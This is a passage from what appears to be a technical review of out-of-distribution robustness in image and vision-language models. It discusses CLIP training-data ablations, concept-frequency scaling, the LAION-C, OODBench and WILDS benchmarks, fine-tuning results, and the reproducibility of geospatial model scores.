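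Still, 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, so a model does learn something about drawings from photographs. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues gradually added renditions to training sets of different sizes, the models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. But adding a small number of renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

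### Whether the result holds for larger models

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that generalisation to new domains remains unsolved even with very large datasets. Their main evidence about scale is that the ratio stayed at about 0.4 as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. They also cite earlier work in which training set size and architecture had little effect on robustness trends.

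This extrapolates far beyond the experiment. All the CLIP models in it used ViT-B/32, a small image encoder. The 57 million images are about a seventh of the number used to train the original CLIP, and about 1% of the 5.4 billion image-caption pairs used to train Perception Encoder, which scores above 96% on ImageNet-R.

A ratio that is stable at low accuracy also may not hold at high accuracy. Suppose a much larger model trained on ordinary web data reaches 90% on the rendition tests. A model trained only on photographs would score about 40% if it kept 0.45 times that accuracy, the ratio in the table above. But the baseline trends in earlier sections are straight on the logit scale, where it is more natural to assume a constant factor in the odds of a correct answer. In the table, removing renditions multiplied those odds by 0.33. Applied to a model at 90%, the same factor gives about 75%.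 The two rules make similar predictions when the better model scores 40% or less, so the experiment can't show which one to extrapolate.

The earlier work on trends is a better reason to expect some gap to persist, but we can't tell from it how large the gap would be for a model trained on billions of images.

The experiment also covers only one kind of shift. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same result for other domains but acknowledge that some would be hard to define. Texture separates most drawings from photographs, but deciding which web photographs share the "domain" of ObjectNet, with its unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, is harder. *LAION-C* (2025) instead leaves the training data alone and builds tests that lie outside web data.

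Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked what pretraining contributes when developers fine-tune CLIP on several styles and test it on another. Across five collections of datasets, a test image's similarity to its closest match in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly. The match between the image's vector and its correct label's vector before fine-tuning was a much better predictor. Accuracy was close to zero for some of the worst-matched images and nearly perfect for the best-matched ones. Every fine-tuning method they tested, including those that led the standard benchmarks, did poorly on badly matched images.

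Part of this result is unsurprising, because CLIP classifies images by this kind of match. An image that CLIP already gets right will usually stay right. We also cannot determine from the score whether CLIP learned to match an image from similar examples or by generalising from different ones. The useful finding is that fine-tuning mostly failed to correct what pretraining had missed.

### Accuracy and the frequency of a concept

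Removing a style from the training data shows how a model performs with almost no exposure to it. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how much exposure a model needs, but for concepts rather than styles. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 test tasks and searched for them in five pretraining datasets. An example counted only if its caption named the concept and an image-tagging model also detected it in the picture. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

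Average performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b·log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of matching pretraining examples, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the task. In a hypothetical case where a is 0 and b is 10 percentage points, expected accuracy is 30% for a concept with 1,000 examples, 40% for one with 10,000, and 50% for one with 100,000. The first ten-point improvement takes 9,000 extra examples and the next takes 90,000. The "exponential data" in the title refers to this pattern, in which each equal step in accuracy multiplies the data required by the same factor.

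Common concepts might also have more training images that closely resemble the test images, so similarity, rather than frequency, could explain the trend. To check, Udandarao and colleagues used the similarity measure from the 2023 pruning study to remove the 50 million LAION-200M images most similar to the tests. Accuracy dropped substantially, but the log-linear relation between concept frequency and accuracy remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million computer-generated image-text pairs with a different mix of concepts.

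These checks show that frequency is a reliable predictor, but they don't prove that it is the whole cause. Rare concepts may also be inherently harder to recognise. A tropical kingbird, for example, has many more close lookalikes than a banana. Only an experiment that changed nothing but how often the same concept appears in training could separate the two effects cleanly.

The relation implies poor performance on rare concepts, and more than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. Different web datasets also tend to lack the same concepts. Concept frequencies in four pretraining datasets had pairwise correlations of 0.63 to 0.97, so combining the datasets would not fill many of the gaps.

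Udandarao and colleagues built *Let It Wag!* to test rare concepts directly. It has 130,000 images covering 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. They ran 40 CLIP models on it, and accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. The gap appeared to narrow among high-capacity models, where each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts.

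Some of that catching up would be expected even if a model's odds of a correct answer improved by the same factor on ImageNet and on rare concepts, which is an equal gain on the logit scale. A model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 55% on rare concepts would then gain about 1.3 points on the rare concepts for each point on ImageNet. The observed slope is steeper than that, which is mildly encouraging, but rare concepts remained harder for all the models tested.

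### Replications and exceptions

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, independently found the same link between frequency and accuracy. They used a language model to list synonyms for each concept and discard captions that meant something else, such as "tiger shark" in a search for tigers. CLIP models with 60–80% accuracy on ImageNet overall scored below 10% on more than ten of its classes, including the night snake.

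Their synonyms also made it possible to distinguish rare words from rare things. In LAION, "ATM" is ten times more common than "cash machine", the name on ImageNet's list. Replacing each class name with its most common synonym raised accuracy without any change to the model or the images. Some failures on "rare concepts" are therefore failures to recognise a rare word, which a user can easily fix by using a more common synonym.

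The most substantial qualification comes from *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). CLIP's accuracy on a class was found to depend less on how often that class appears in the training data than an ordinary classifier's does, and the dependence weakens as the training set grows. The paper's search of YFCC-15M captions found fewer than ten examples each for 29 ImageNet classes, though it may have missed some. A CLIP model trained on this dataset still reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of those classes. It classified every test image correctly for one class with three counted examples, but scored 0% for another with one.

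CLIP's training method is part of the explanation. An ordinary ImageNet classifier chooses among all 1,000 classes at every step, so common classes always compete with rare ones. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in the current batch, which cover a small part of its vocabulary. When Wen and colleagues gave an ordinary classifier a random subset of classes to choose from at each step, its bias towards common classes fell. Rare classes still did worse on average, even for CLIP models trained on two billion pairs, so these exceptions don't overturn the log-linear relation, though they do make it a poor guide to any single concept.

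Language models show similar exceptions. According to *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, given five worked examples, named a star's constellation with 84% accuracy, even though a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the pretraining data.

Larger collections seem to cover more rare cases. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion different image-text pairs. Every model processed 100 billion pairs in total, so the smaller collection was repeated ten times and the amount of computation was the same. For the largest model, the bigger collection raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.7 points, from 74.4% to 75.1%. On Dollar Street,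 a set of photographs of household items from around the world, accuracy at identifying where a picture came from rose by 5.4 points, from 40.9% to 46.3%, but accuracy at recognising the items rose by only 1.2 points, from 51.4% to 52.6%.

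## New test sets built to lie outside web data

Retraining a model without sketches shows how much it depended on them, but outsiders cannot retrain GPT-4o, and few could afford to retrain an encoder that learned from billions of images. Researchers can instead test the existing model on new images that its training data almost certainly lacked. It is hard to show, however, that the web contains nothing similar.

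### Why ImageNet-C stopped testing novelty

When Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C in 2019, most image classifiers were trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Noise, blur and compression damage were new to them, so a good score meant that a model could handle unfamiliar damage. Web images often have these flaws. *LAION-C* reports that a search of LAION-400M for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms easily found similar images for every category.

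Strong models' scores have also flattened on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes, and large models lose little accuracy as the corruption gets stronger. But the small, web-trained CLIP model that Huang and colleagues tested still got most ImageNet-C images wrong, so having such images on the web evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to them.

### Six distortions for LAION-C

LAION-C groups ImageNet's validation photographs into 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat, chair and tool. The small number of classes let the team test people on the same task. After removing ambiguous photographs, the team kept 273 per class and applied six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to produce 131,040 test images.

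The table shows average accuracy across the five strengths for ViT-H, a large image encoder pretrained on LAION-2B with CLIP's method and then fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The last column gives its accuracy after further fine-tuning on distorted photographs.

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a patch of similar colour from another image | 45.2% | 80.6% |
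| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short coloured line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and misaligns the colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other images | 24.6% | 67.4% |

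The fine-tuning experiment tests whether the distortions make the object impossible to identify. The team applied the six distortions to more than 336,000 ImageNet training images and fine-tuned the model on them. At the greatest strength of Vertical Lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the distorted images must still contain enough information to identify the object. The size of the gains also suggests that web pretraining had not taught the model to handle these distortions. The fine-tuned model may use cues that no person would, so its scores are not a realistic target for ordinary models.

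The evidence that the distortions are new to web-trained models is good but indirect. The team measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two image sets' feature vectors. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The team also treated lower accuracy on LAION-C as a sign of novelty, but this is weaker evidence because an image can be hard to recognise without being unfamiliar. For example, Stickers at full strength hides about 92% of the object. Neither measure rules out a few similar images among billions, and the web certainly contains some, since photo mosaics and glitch art are established art forms.

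### Models against people

Nineteen university students each classified 600 distorted images in a darkened booth, giving 11,400 judgements. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons, and could earn cash bonuses for high accuracy. They practised only on distortions that were not among the six in the test. The team also tested 58 vision models, and ran GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on part of the dataset.

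| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 18.8% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 23.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 7.0% |
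| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 19.9% |

ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, falls far behind people on every distortion. EVA-G, a large pretrained model, beats the best human average by 12 points, but its whole lead comes from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers distortions. On the other three, the best person beats EVA-G, and at the greatest strength of Vertical Lines, people outperform every model tested.

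This is the strongest evidence so far that scale produced some real generalisation. CLIP's high scores on sketches could reflect the drawings in its training data, but that is a much less plausible explanation for scores on photographs cut into bent vertical lines. All the large pretrained models in the team's main results scored between 36% and 68%, while networks trained only on ImageNet scored between 19% and 33%.

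The comparison doesn't show which kind of scale matters. After pretraining on LAION-2B, ViT-H averaged 57.3% and the smaller ViT-B/32 averaged 36.4%, but ViT-H also divides images into finer patches, which may account for some of the difference. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k averaged 47.1%, with almost the same standard ImageNet accuracy as the ViT-B/32, so more data was not enough on its own. The experiments that removed renditions from CLIP's training data also used ViT-B/32, so they may understate how well larger models generalise.

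EVA-G's training task may have helped too. Its developers hid parts of about 30 million images and trained the model to predict what a CLIP model would compute for the hidden parts. Stickers and shapes also hide parts of an image, and the LAION-C team suggests that this kind of training prepares a model for them. That could help explain two of EVA-G's three wins, which were on these distortions. But the larger version of BEiT-v2, which also learned from partly hidden images, scored only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, so the explanation is incomplete.

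The claim that models match or beat the best people also depends on how the best are chosen. The team's main comparison picks the best model and the best person separately in each condition, so no single model has to win in all of them. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the best person on each came from a group of about six, while the best model came from 58. EVA-G's average doesn't have this problem because it comes from a single model.

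The test's design imposes more serious limits. Telling a bird from a boat is easier than telling two kinds of bird apart. The distortions are also synthetic, and some, such as 1,000 coloured shapes laid over the image, would never occur in footage from a driving camera. The team set the distortion strengths so that either people or a ViT-B model would do no better than chance at the highest level, and a different choice would have changed the average scores. Success on LAION-C shows that a model can handle some unusual distortions of familiar photographs, but not that it can handle unusual scenes in general.

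### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different images. The LAION-C team measured this with error consistency:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and pₑ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. If a person and a model are each right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 36% of images and both wrong on 16%, so pₑ is 0.52. If pₒ is 0.70, κ is (0.70 − 0.52)/0.48, or about 0.38. A κ of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same images.

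Error consistency between models and people never exceeded about 0.45. Studies of older models had found a similar range, so models had become much more accurate, but their mistakes had not become more like people's. One likely reason is that models use the background. When stickers cover nearly all of an object, a strip of sky may still suggest a bird, and some models seem to use such cues better than people do. When GPT-4o was wrong on Stickers, it had typically named something in the pasted patches. Gemini described the head and front legs of a dog when shown a fish under the mildest Mosaic distortion.

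Only one person judged each image, so the experiment didn't measure how consistent people are with each other. Some of the disagreement between people and models may therefore be ordinary variation among observers. Even so, a human supervisor could not safely assume that a model with human-level accuracy will succeed on images that people find easy.

### OODBench and ordinary photographs

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests unfamiliar cases without artificial distortions, using existing photographs of everyday scenes and city streets in which annotators had already labelled the objects. Two image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each object's name matched its photograph. The team flagged an image-category pair as out-of-distribution if its score fell below 0.05 or if another category scored higher. They put pairs flagged by only one model in a "simple" group and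 pairs flagged by both in a "hard" group, with some human checking.

The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions on these pairs, 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard. Each pair has one question about whether the image contains the object and another about whether it does not, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. The comparison group consists of pairs that neither scoring model flagged.

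| Model | Unflagged pairs | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.1% | 64.4% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8% | 63.0% | 60.7% |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9% | 69.6% | 59.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
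| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |

Accuracy on the hard group was 22 to 33 points lower than on unflagged pairs. Part of this gap depends on the prompt. When Lin and colleagues asked for step-by-step analysis, Gemini's accuracy on the hard group rose to 73.5%. The same request lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on unflagged pairs from 92.0% to 78.1%.

The main objection is that selecting pairs that CLIP and BLIP-2 match poorly will tend to produce a test set that is hard for similar models, as happened with ImageNet-A and ResNet-50. Several of the tested models use CLIP or a close relative as their image encoder. Removing flagged pairs from the comparison group widens the gap further.

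When Lin and colleagues replaced the scoring models with GroupViT and LiT, the accuracy of four tested models changed by at most 2.2 points. But both replacements, like CLIP, learned to match images with text, so they may share its weaknesses. The team also tried one to four scoring models and chose two, the number at which the tested models generally did worst.

Another check used YOLOv8, an object detector, to find hard examples in the everyday photographs. Gemini lost 6 points on YOLOv8's examples and 25 on the pairs flagged by both CLIP and BLIP-2. Qwen2.5-VL lost 32 points on YOLOv8's examples and 18 on the flagged pairs. Only 206 of the 5,079 flagged pairs were also among YOLOv8's examples. Lin and colleagues conclude that their pairs are out-of-distribution, not merely hard. But the results would be the same if each selecting model had picked images that are hard for models like itself.

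Many of the flagged objects are also ordinary, such as a book in a living room or a car far down a road. The rule about higher-scoring categories can flag an object just because something more prominent is in the same picture. Lin and colleagues examined 50 open models trained on COCO, one of the photograph collections, and found that the training text rarely mentioned objects selected this way. OODBench therefore seems to measure how well models detect things that captions leave out. Missing a distant car is a weakness, but it differs from failing in a new country or with a new camera.

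### Unusual images and current models

OODBench tested models from GPT-4o's generation. More recent tests show clear progress, although large failures remain. On *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 13 to 19 points higher than GPT-5 on each of three broad groups of tasks.

*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models report what they see or what they expect, using 4,500 questions about rare but real situations. In one example, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum, but most models report 114, the correct answer. The images are web photographs, plus generated pictures where the team could not find enough photographs. Each model first answered without the image, and the team excluded the questions it got right that way. On the rest, GPT-5.5 scored 69.9%, Gemini 3 Flash 68.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 65.9%.

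Larger models did better in Ma and colleagues' tests. Accuracy rose from 28.8% to 54.9% between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models, and from 42.9% to 63.0% in the InternVL3.5 family. The larger models also stuck to their original blind answers less often. Ma and colleagues say that scale does not solve the problem, but their results show only that it had not done so at the sizes tested.

Impossible scenes appear to be harder for models. For *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of things such as burning ice and a cat larger than a house, then asked about the objects, their colours and their positions. People answered 96.0% of the questions correctly and the best model about 60%. The images are artificial, as in LAION-C, but here people are far ahead. LAION-C's task is also different, because a model can choose among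 16 broad classes without describing how objects relate to each other.

Even newer models fail on some ordinary photographs. For *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) collected 546 real photographs containing mirrors or glass and asked models to count both the visible appearances of an object and the physical objects that produce them. For example, a cat seen once directly and once in a mirror counts as two appearances but one physical object.

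| Participant | Overall score (out of 100) | Question groups answered entirely correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five people | 97.1 | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 36.5 | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28.8 | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8 | 3.4% |

The last column is a strict measure because a single error fails a whole group, and each group contains about seven questions on average. People still pass almost every group. Lu and colleagues chose photographs because they contained mirrors and glass, not because a particular model had failed on them, so the objection to OODBench is weaker here. Mirrors are also common in web photographs. Unfamiliar images therefore don't easily explain the failures, which probably have more to do with working out which reflections belong to the same object.

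## Field datasets: wildlife cameras, satellites, hospitals and tables

Most of the tests described so far use images that researchers distorted, generated or picked because they were difficult for models. An ecologist who puts a camera in a new forest can't control how the light, plants and animals differ from those at the old site. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real use of this kind. They chose the data and the measures of success with specialists in each application.

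### Ten datasets and their baseline gaps

Every example in WILDS belongs to a domain, such as a particular camera, hospital or country. If P_d is the distribution of examples in domain d, the training and test data are two mixtures of domains:

P_train = Σ q_d·P_d and P_test = Σ r_d·P_d

Here q_d and r_d are the shares of domain d in training and in testing. In some datasets, every test domain has a training share of zero, so the model is tested only on new places. In others, all the test domains occur in training, but some make up only a small part of it, and the score depends on the model's performance on the domain where it does worst.

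Three of the image datasets come up repeatedly in work on pretrained models:

- iWildCam has about 203,000 photographs from cameras that heat or motion sets off, and the model must name the animal from a list of 182 species. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) counts 243 cameras in the training set and 48 other cameras in the shifted test set.
- Camelyon17 has about 456,000 small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, collected at five hospitals. The model must decide whether a patch contains tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply the training data.
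- FMoW has about 524,000 satellite images showing 62 types of building or land use. Models train on images from before 2013 and face images from 2016 onwards, in five world regions. There are far fewer images of Africa than of the Americas.

Koh and colleagues trained a standard network on each dataset. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

| Dataset | What changes | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
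|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| FMoW | Year and region | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| PovertyMap (wealth from satellite images) | Country | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| GlobalWheat (finding heads of wheat) | Country | Detection accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| RxRx1 (genetic treatments of cells) | Laboratory batch | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
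| OGB-MolPCBA (properties of molecules) | Molecular structure | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Group mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Amazon (review ratings) | Reviewer | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Py150 (code completion) | Code repository | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

For CivilComments and Amazon, the in-distribution figure is simply the average over all groups or reviewers.

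Macro F1 gives rare species as much weight as common ones. For each species, precision is the share of photographs labelled with that species that really show it, and recall is the share of that species' photographs that the model finds. The F1 score combines the two,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all species. Suppose 980 of 1,000 photographs show deer and 20 show leopards. A model that always answers "deer" has an accuracy of 98%, but its F1 is 99 for deer and 0 for leopards, so its macro F1 is only about 49. Ecologists care most about rare and endangered animals, which is why Koh and colleagues chose this measure. Worst-group accuracy has a similar purpose. One FMoW model classified 55.3% of images from the Americas correctly and 32.8% of those from Africa, and its score is the African figure.

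A low score on new data could also mean that the new data are harder, as when wheat heads are difficult to tell apart in a dense crop. To check this on FMoW, Koh and colleagues kept the test images fixed and trained a second model on a mixture that included images from the test distribution. It reached 48.6% in the worst region, compared with 32.3% for the model trained without them, so the same kind of network can do better on these images when it is trained on similar ones. The Camelyon17 comparison lacks this control. Its 93.2% was measured on slides from the training hospitals, so part of the gap could come from harder slides at the new hospital.

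The benchmark also leaves out natural shifts that hardly reduced accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested and dropped several of these, including object recognition for driving in new locations and sentiment classification of Yelp reviews by new users. WILDS therefore shows how much a natural shift can reduce accuracy, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a new shift is to do so.

Specialised training methods did poorly. CORAL penalises a network when the averages and covariances of its features differ between domains. IRM penalises features that would need a different final classifier in each domain, and Group DRO concentrates training on the domain with the highest loss. On new iWildCam cameras, CORAL scored 32.8, IRM 15.1 and Group DRO 23.9, while ordinary training scored 31.0. CivilComments was the only dataset where all three improved on ordinary training, and Group DRO raised worst-group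 accuracy there from 56.0% to 70.0%.

### Fine-tuning CLIP on wildlife and satellite images

CLIP performs poorly on these tasks without fine-tuning. The fairly small ViT-B/16 version has a zero-shot macro F1 of 8.7 on the in-distribution iWildCam cameras and 11.0 on the new ones. On FMoW, it classifies 20.4% of the in-distribution images correctly. Developers therefore have to fine-tune it, and two methods show how much progress they have made.

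*AutoFT* (2024) learns the fine-tuning procedure. It tries up to 500 combinations of loss functions and training settings for a few steps each, and keeps the one that does best on up to 1,000 labelled images from a shifted validation set. For iWildCam, those images come from cameras that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) introduces SAE-FT. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents CLIP's image vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any image. SAE-FT adds a penalty when fine-tuning activates features that were inactive in the original CLIP.

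| Model | iWildCam, familiar cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, average | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 47.0 | 31.0 | 55.5% | 35.7% |
| Small CLIP, plain fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5% | 39.2% |
| Small CLIP, SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 69.2% | 42.8% |
| Large CLIP, AutoFT | 63.5 | 52.0 | 72.1% | 51.8% |

The large CLIP model beat every earlier entry on the public WILDS leaderboard for both datasets. Its macro F1 on new cameras is 21 points above the original baseline, a big practical improvement. The gap between familiar and new cameras narrowed much less, from 16.0 points to 11.5, and some narrowing would be expected as scores rise. If macro F1 followed the logit rule that fits accuracies, a model that scores 63.5 on familiar cameras would score about 47 on new ones. The actual score was 52.0, roughly five points higher. AutoFT's use of labelled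 photographs from other new cameras may explain part of the difference.

On FMoW, average accuracy and worst-region accuracy both rose by about 16 points, so the gap between them stayed at about 20. That gap also includes differences between regions that exist in any year. By this measure, better pretrained models have improved accuracy in every region without bringing the worst one closer to the average.

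Accuracy gives a more favourable picture than macro F1. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on iWildCam and found an accuracy of 76.2% on familiar cameras and 76.3% on new ones, while its macro F1 fell from 53.9 to 45.4. A larger share of its errors on the new cameras must have involved rarer species, which hardly affect accuracy. The zero-shot model, which had not trained on either group, scored 15.5% on the new cameras and 10.0% on the familiar ones, so the new cameras' photographs may also be slightly easier overall. Smaller CLIP models still lost four or five percentage points of accuracy.

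Satellite images show a similar pattern. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, plain fine-tuning of the small CLIP model gave 69.4% accuracy on FMoW images from the training years and 61.2% on later ones. In SAE-FT's comparison, the same kind of model had nearly the same in-distribution accuracy, 68.6%, but only 40.2% on later images from the worst region. A model that loses only eight points on average can therefore still be wrong more often than right in one region. Koh and colleagues' results with mixed training sets suggest that accuracy in that region can be improved, but that the model needs recent examples from it.

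WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, worked on the ImageNet tests but is of little use on iWildCam. On new cameras, an equal mixture scored 30.8 and the best mixture 33.1, both below the 35.6 of plain fine-tuning in the same comparison. On FMoW, the best mixture gained about two points in the worst region. The iWildCam result makes sense if WiSE-FT works by preserving the zero-shot model's abilities, since that model has very little ability to recognize camera-trap species.

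### Slides and scans from new hospitals

The drop in accuracy at new hospitals on Camelyon17 is still easy to reproduce. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes a network trained from scratch on the usual three hospitals. Its accuracy was 96.6% on held-out patches from those hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two. Someone who tested it at only one of the new hospitals could have misjudged its accuracy at the other by more than 11 points. Koh and colleagues suggest that differences in stain colour are the likely main cause of such drops.

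General pretraining gives a weak starting point here. In AutoFT's experiments, zero-shot CLIP scored 56.5% on PatchCamelyon, a related two-class task where guessing would give about 50%. The best method raised this to 79.5% with 32-shot training. Miller and colleagues had already found that pretraining on ImageNet didn't remove the wide spread of Camelyon17 scores at the new hospital. It is also hard to choose a pretrained model in advance. *Benchmarking Low Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) found that no single model or size was best on ImageNet, iWildCam and Camelyon. Of two networks pretrained with DINO, the smaller did better on tumour slides from both familiar and new hospitals.

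None of those models learned from large collections of pathology slides, so they can't show what specialised pretraining would achieve. Radiology offers a better test. Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, pretrained two networks on 2.1 million three-dimensional CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources. The networks learned by filling in hidden parts of scans, which requires no labels. They were then fine-tuned and tested on 108 tasks, including seven datasets chosen for a domain shift.

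The main comparison for outlining organs and tumours was with nnU-Net, a strong program that trains a new network from scratch for each dataset. The usual measure is the Dice score,

Dice = 2·|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where A is the region that the model marks and B the region that an expert marked. On a scale of 0 to 100, a perfect match scores 100. Over 34 datasets, the better nnFoundation network scored 1.9 points more than nnU-Net on average. None of the earlier radiology models in the comparison beat nnU-Net at all, although several had looked better in narrower tests. In classification, pretraining added 8.3 points to the area under the ROC curve, a ranking score, compared with training from scratch.

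This is the most encouraging evidence from a specialised field. It suggests that pretraining can help when its data come from many institutions and from the same kinds of scanner as the task. But a higher average doesn't establish that a model's performance drops less when it moves to a new hospital.

### Satellite models against ordinary ones

Geospatial foundation models are large networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images for reuse in tasks such as crop mapping and flood detection. If CLIP fails on satellite images because the web has too few of them, these models should do better. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight such models on 11 tasks, using pairs of datasets that differ in source, period, place, scale or sensor.

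The geospatial models did about 20% worse out-of-distribution, regardless of their architecture, size, pretraining or fine-tuning method. They were about as robust as general vision models and even models trained only on the labelled task data. No geospatial model was consistently best. With full fine-tuning, the top three each came first on one or two types of shift.

Some of the 20% drop may arise because the two datasets come from different sources and differ in difficulty, as wheat fields do. That would affect all the models alike, so the comparison between specialised, general and supervised models is more informative than the size of the drop. It is also stronger evidence against the idea that pretraining on the right sensor is enough.

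*MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) introduced five environmental tasks with data from around the world and found that pretraining tends to improve robustness when training data are limited. This is compatible with EarthShift's result if EarthShift's tasks have enough labels for a supervised model to match a pretrained one.

Synthetic changes give a different ranking again. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) added haze, blur, noise, rotation and similar changes to aerial images. On one scene-classification task, SatMAE++, which learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images, fell from 91.4% to 67.5% on average. The large version of RemoteCLIP, which learned from captions, fell only from 95.5% to 90.3%. So the choice of pretraining method gave a large advantage under synthetic changes, but EarthShift found no such advantage when the place, period or sensor changed.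 Taori and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between synthetic and natural shifts among ImageNet models.

The best satellite model is also hard to identify, even on familiar data. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers and extracted 11,488 results. In 252 cases, at least two papers reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark with the same general procedure, such as full fine-tuning.

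| Difference between the highest and lowest reported score | Cases (of 252) |
|---|---|
| 5 points or more | 47 |
| 10 points or more | 18 |
| More than 20 points | 6 |

The median difference was 0.1 points, so most of the repeated results agree. Some of that agreement may come from papers copying each other's numbers. When results do disagree, the differences are large. For example, two papers report scores of 30.1 and 62.2 for a model called CROMA on the same task of mapping cashew plantations. Both figures could be correct, because the papers may have used different output networks with CROMA or prepared the images differently, but they don't give enough detail to find out.

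Such differences are as large as many of the robustness gains in this field. The wildlife results also vary between teams. Plain fine-tuning of the small CLIP model scored 35.0 on new iWildCam cameras in AutoFT's experiments and 22.3 in those of Yuan and colleagues, a larger gap than the one between most competing methods. Claims that one model is more robust than another are therefore much more reliable when a single team has run both.

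Corley and colleagues also found that 94 of the 126 papers that name their pretraining data used a combination that no other paper used, so the effects of data and network are as hard to separate as they are for CLIP's successors. The audit cites earlier work in which satellite models' apparent lead over ImageNet-trained networks shrank or vanished when image size and data were held constant.

### Spreadsheets and simulated physics

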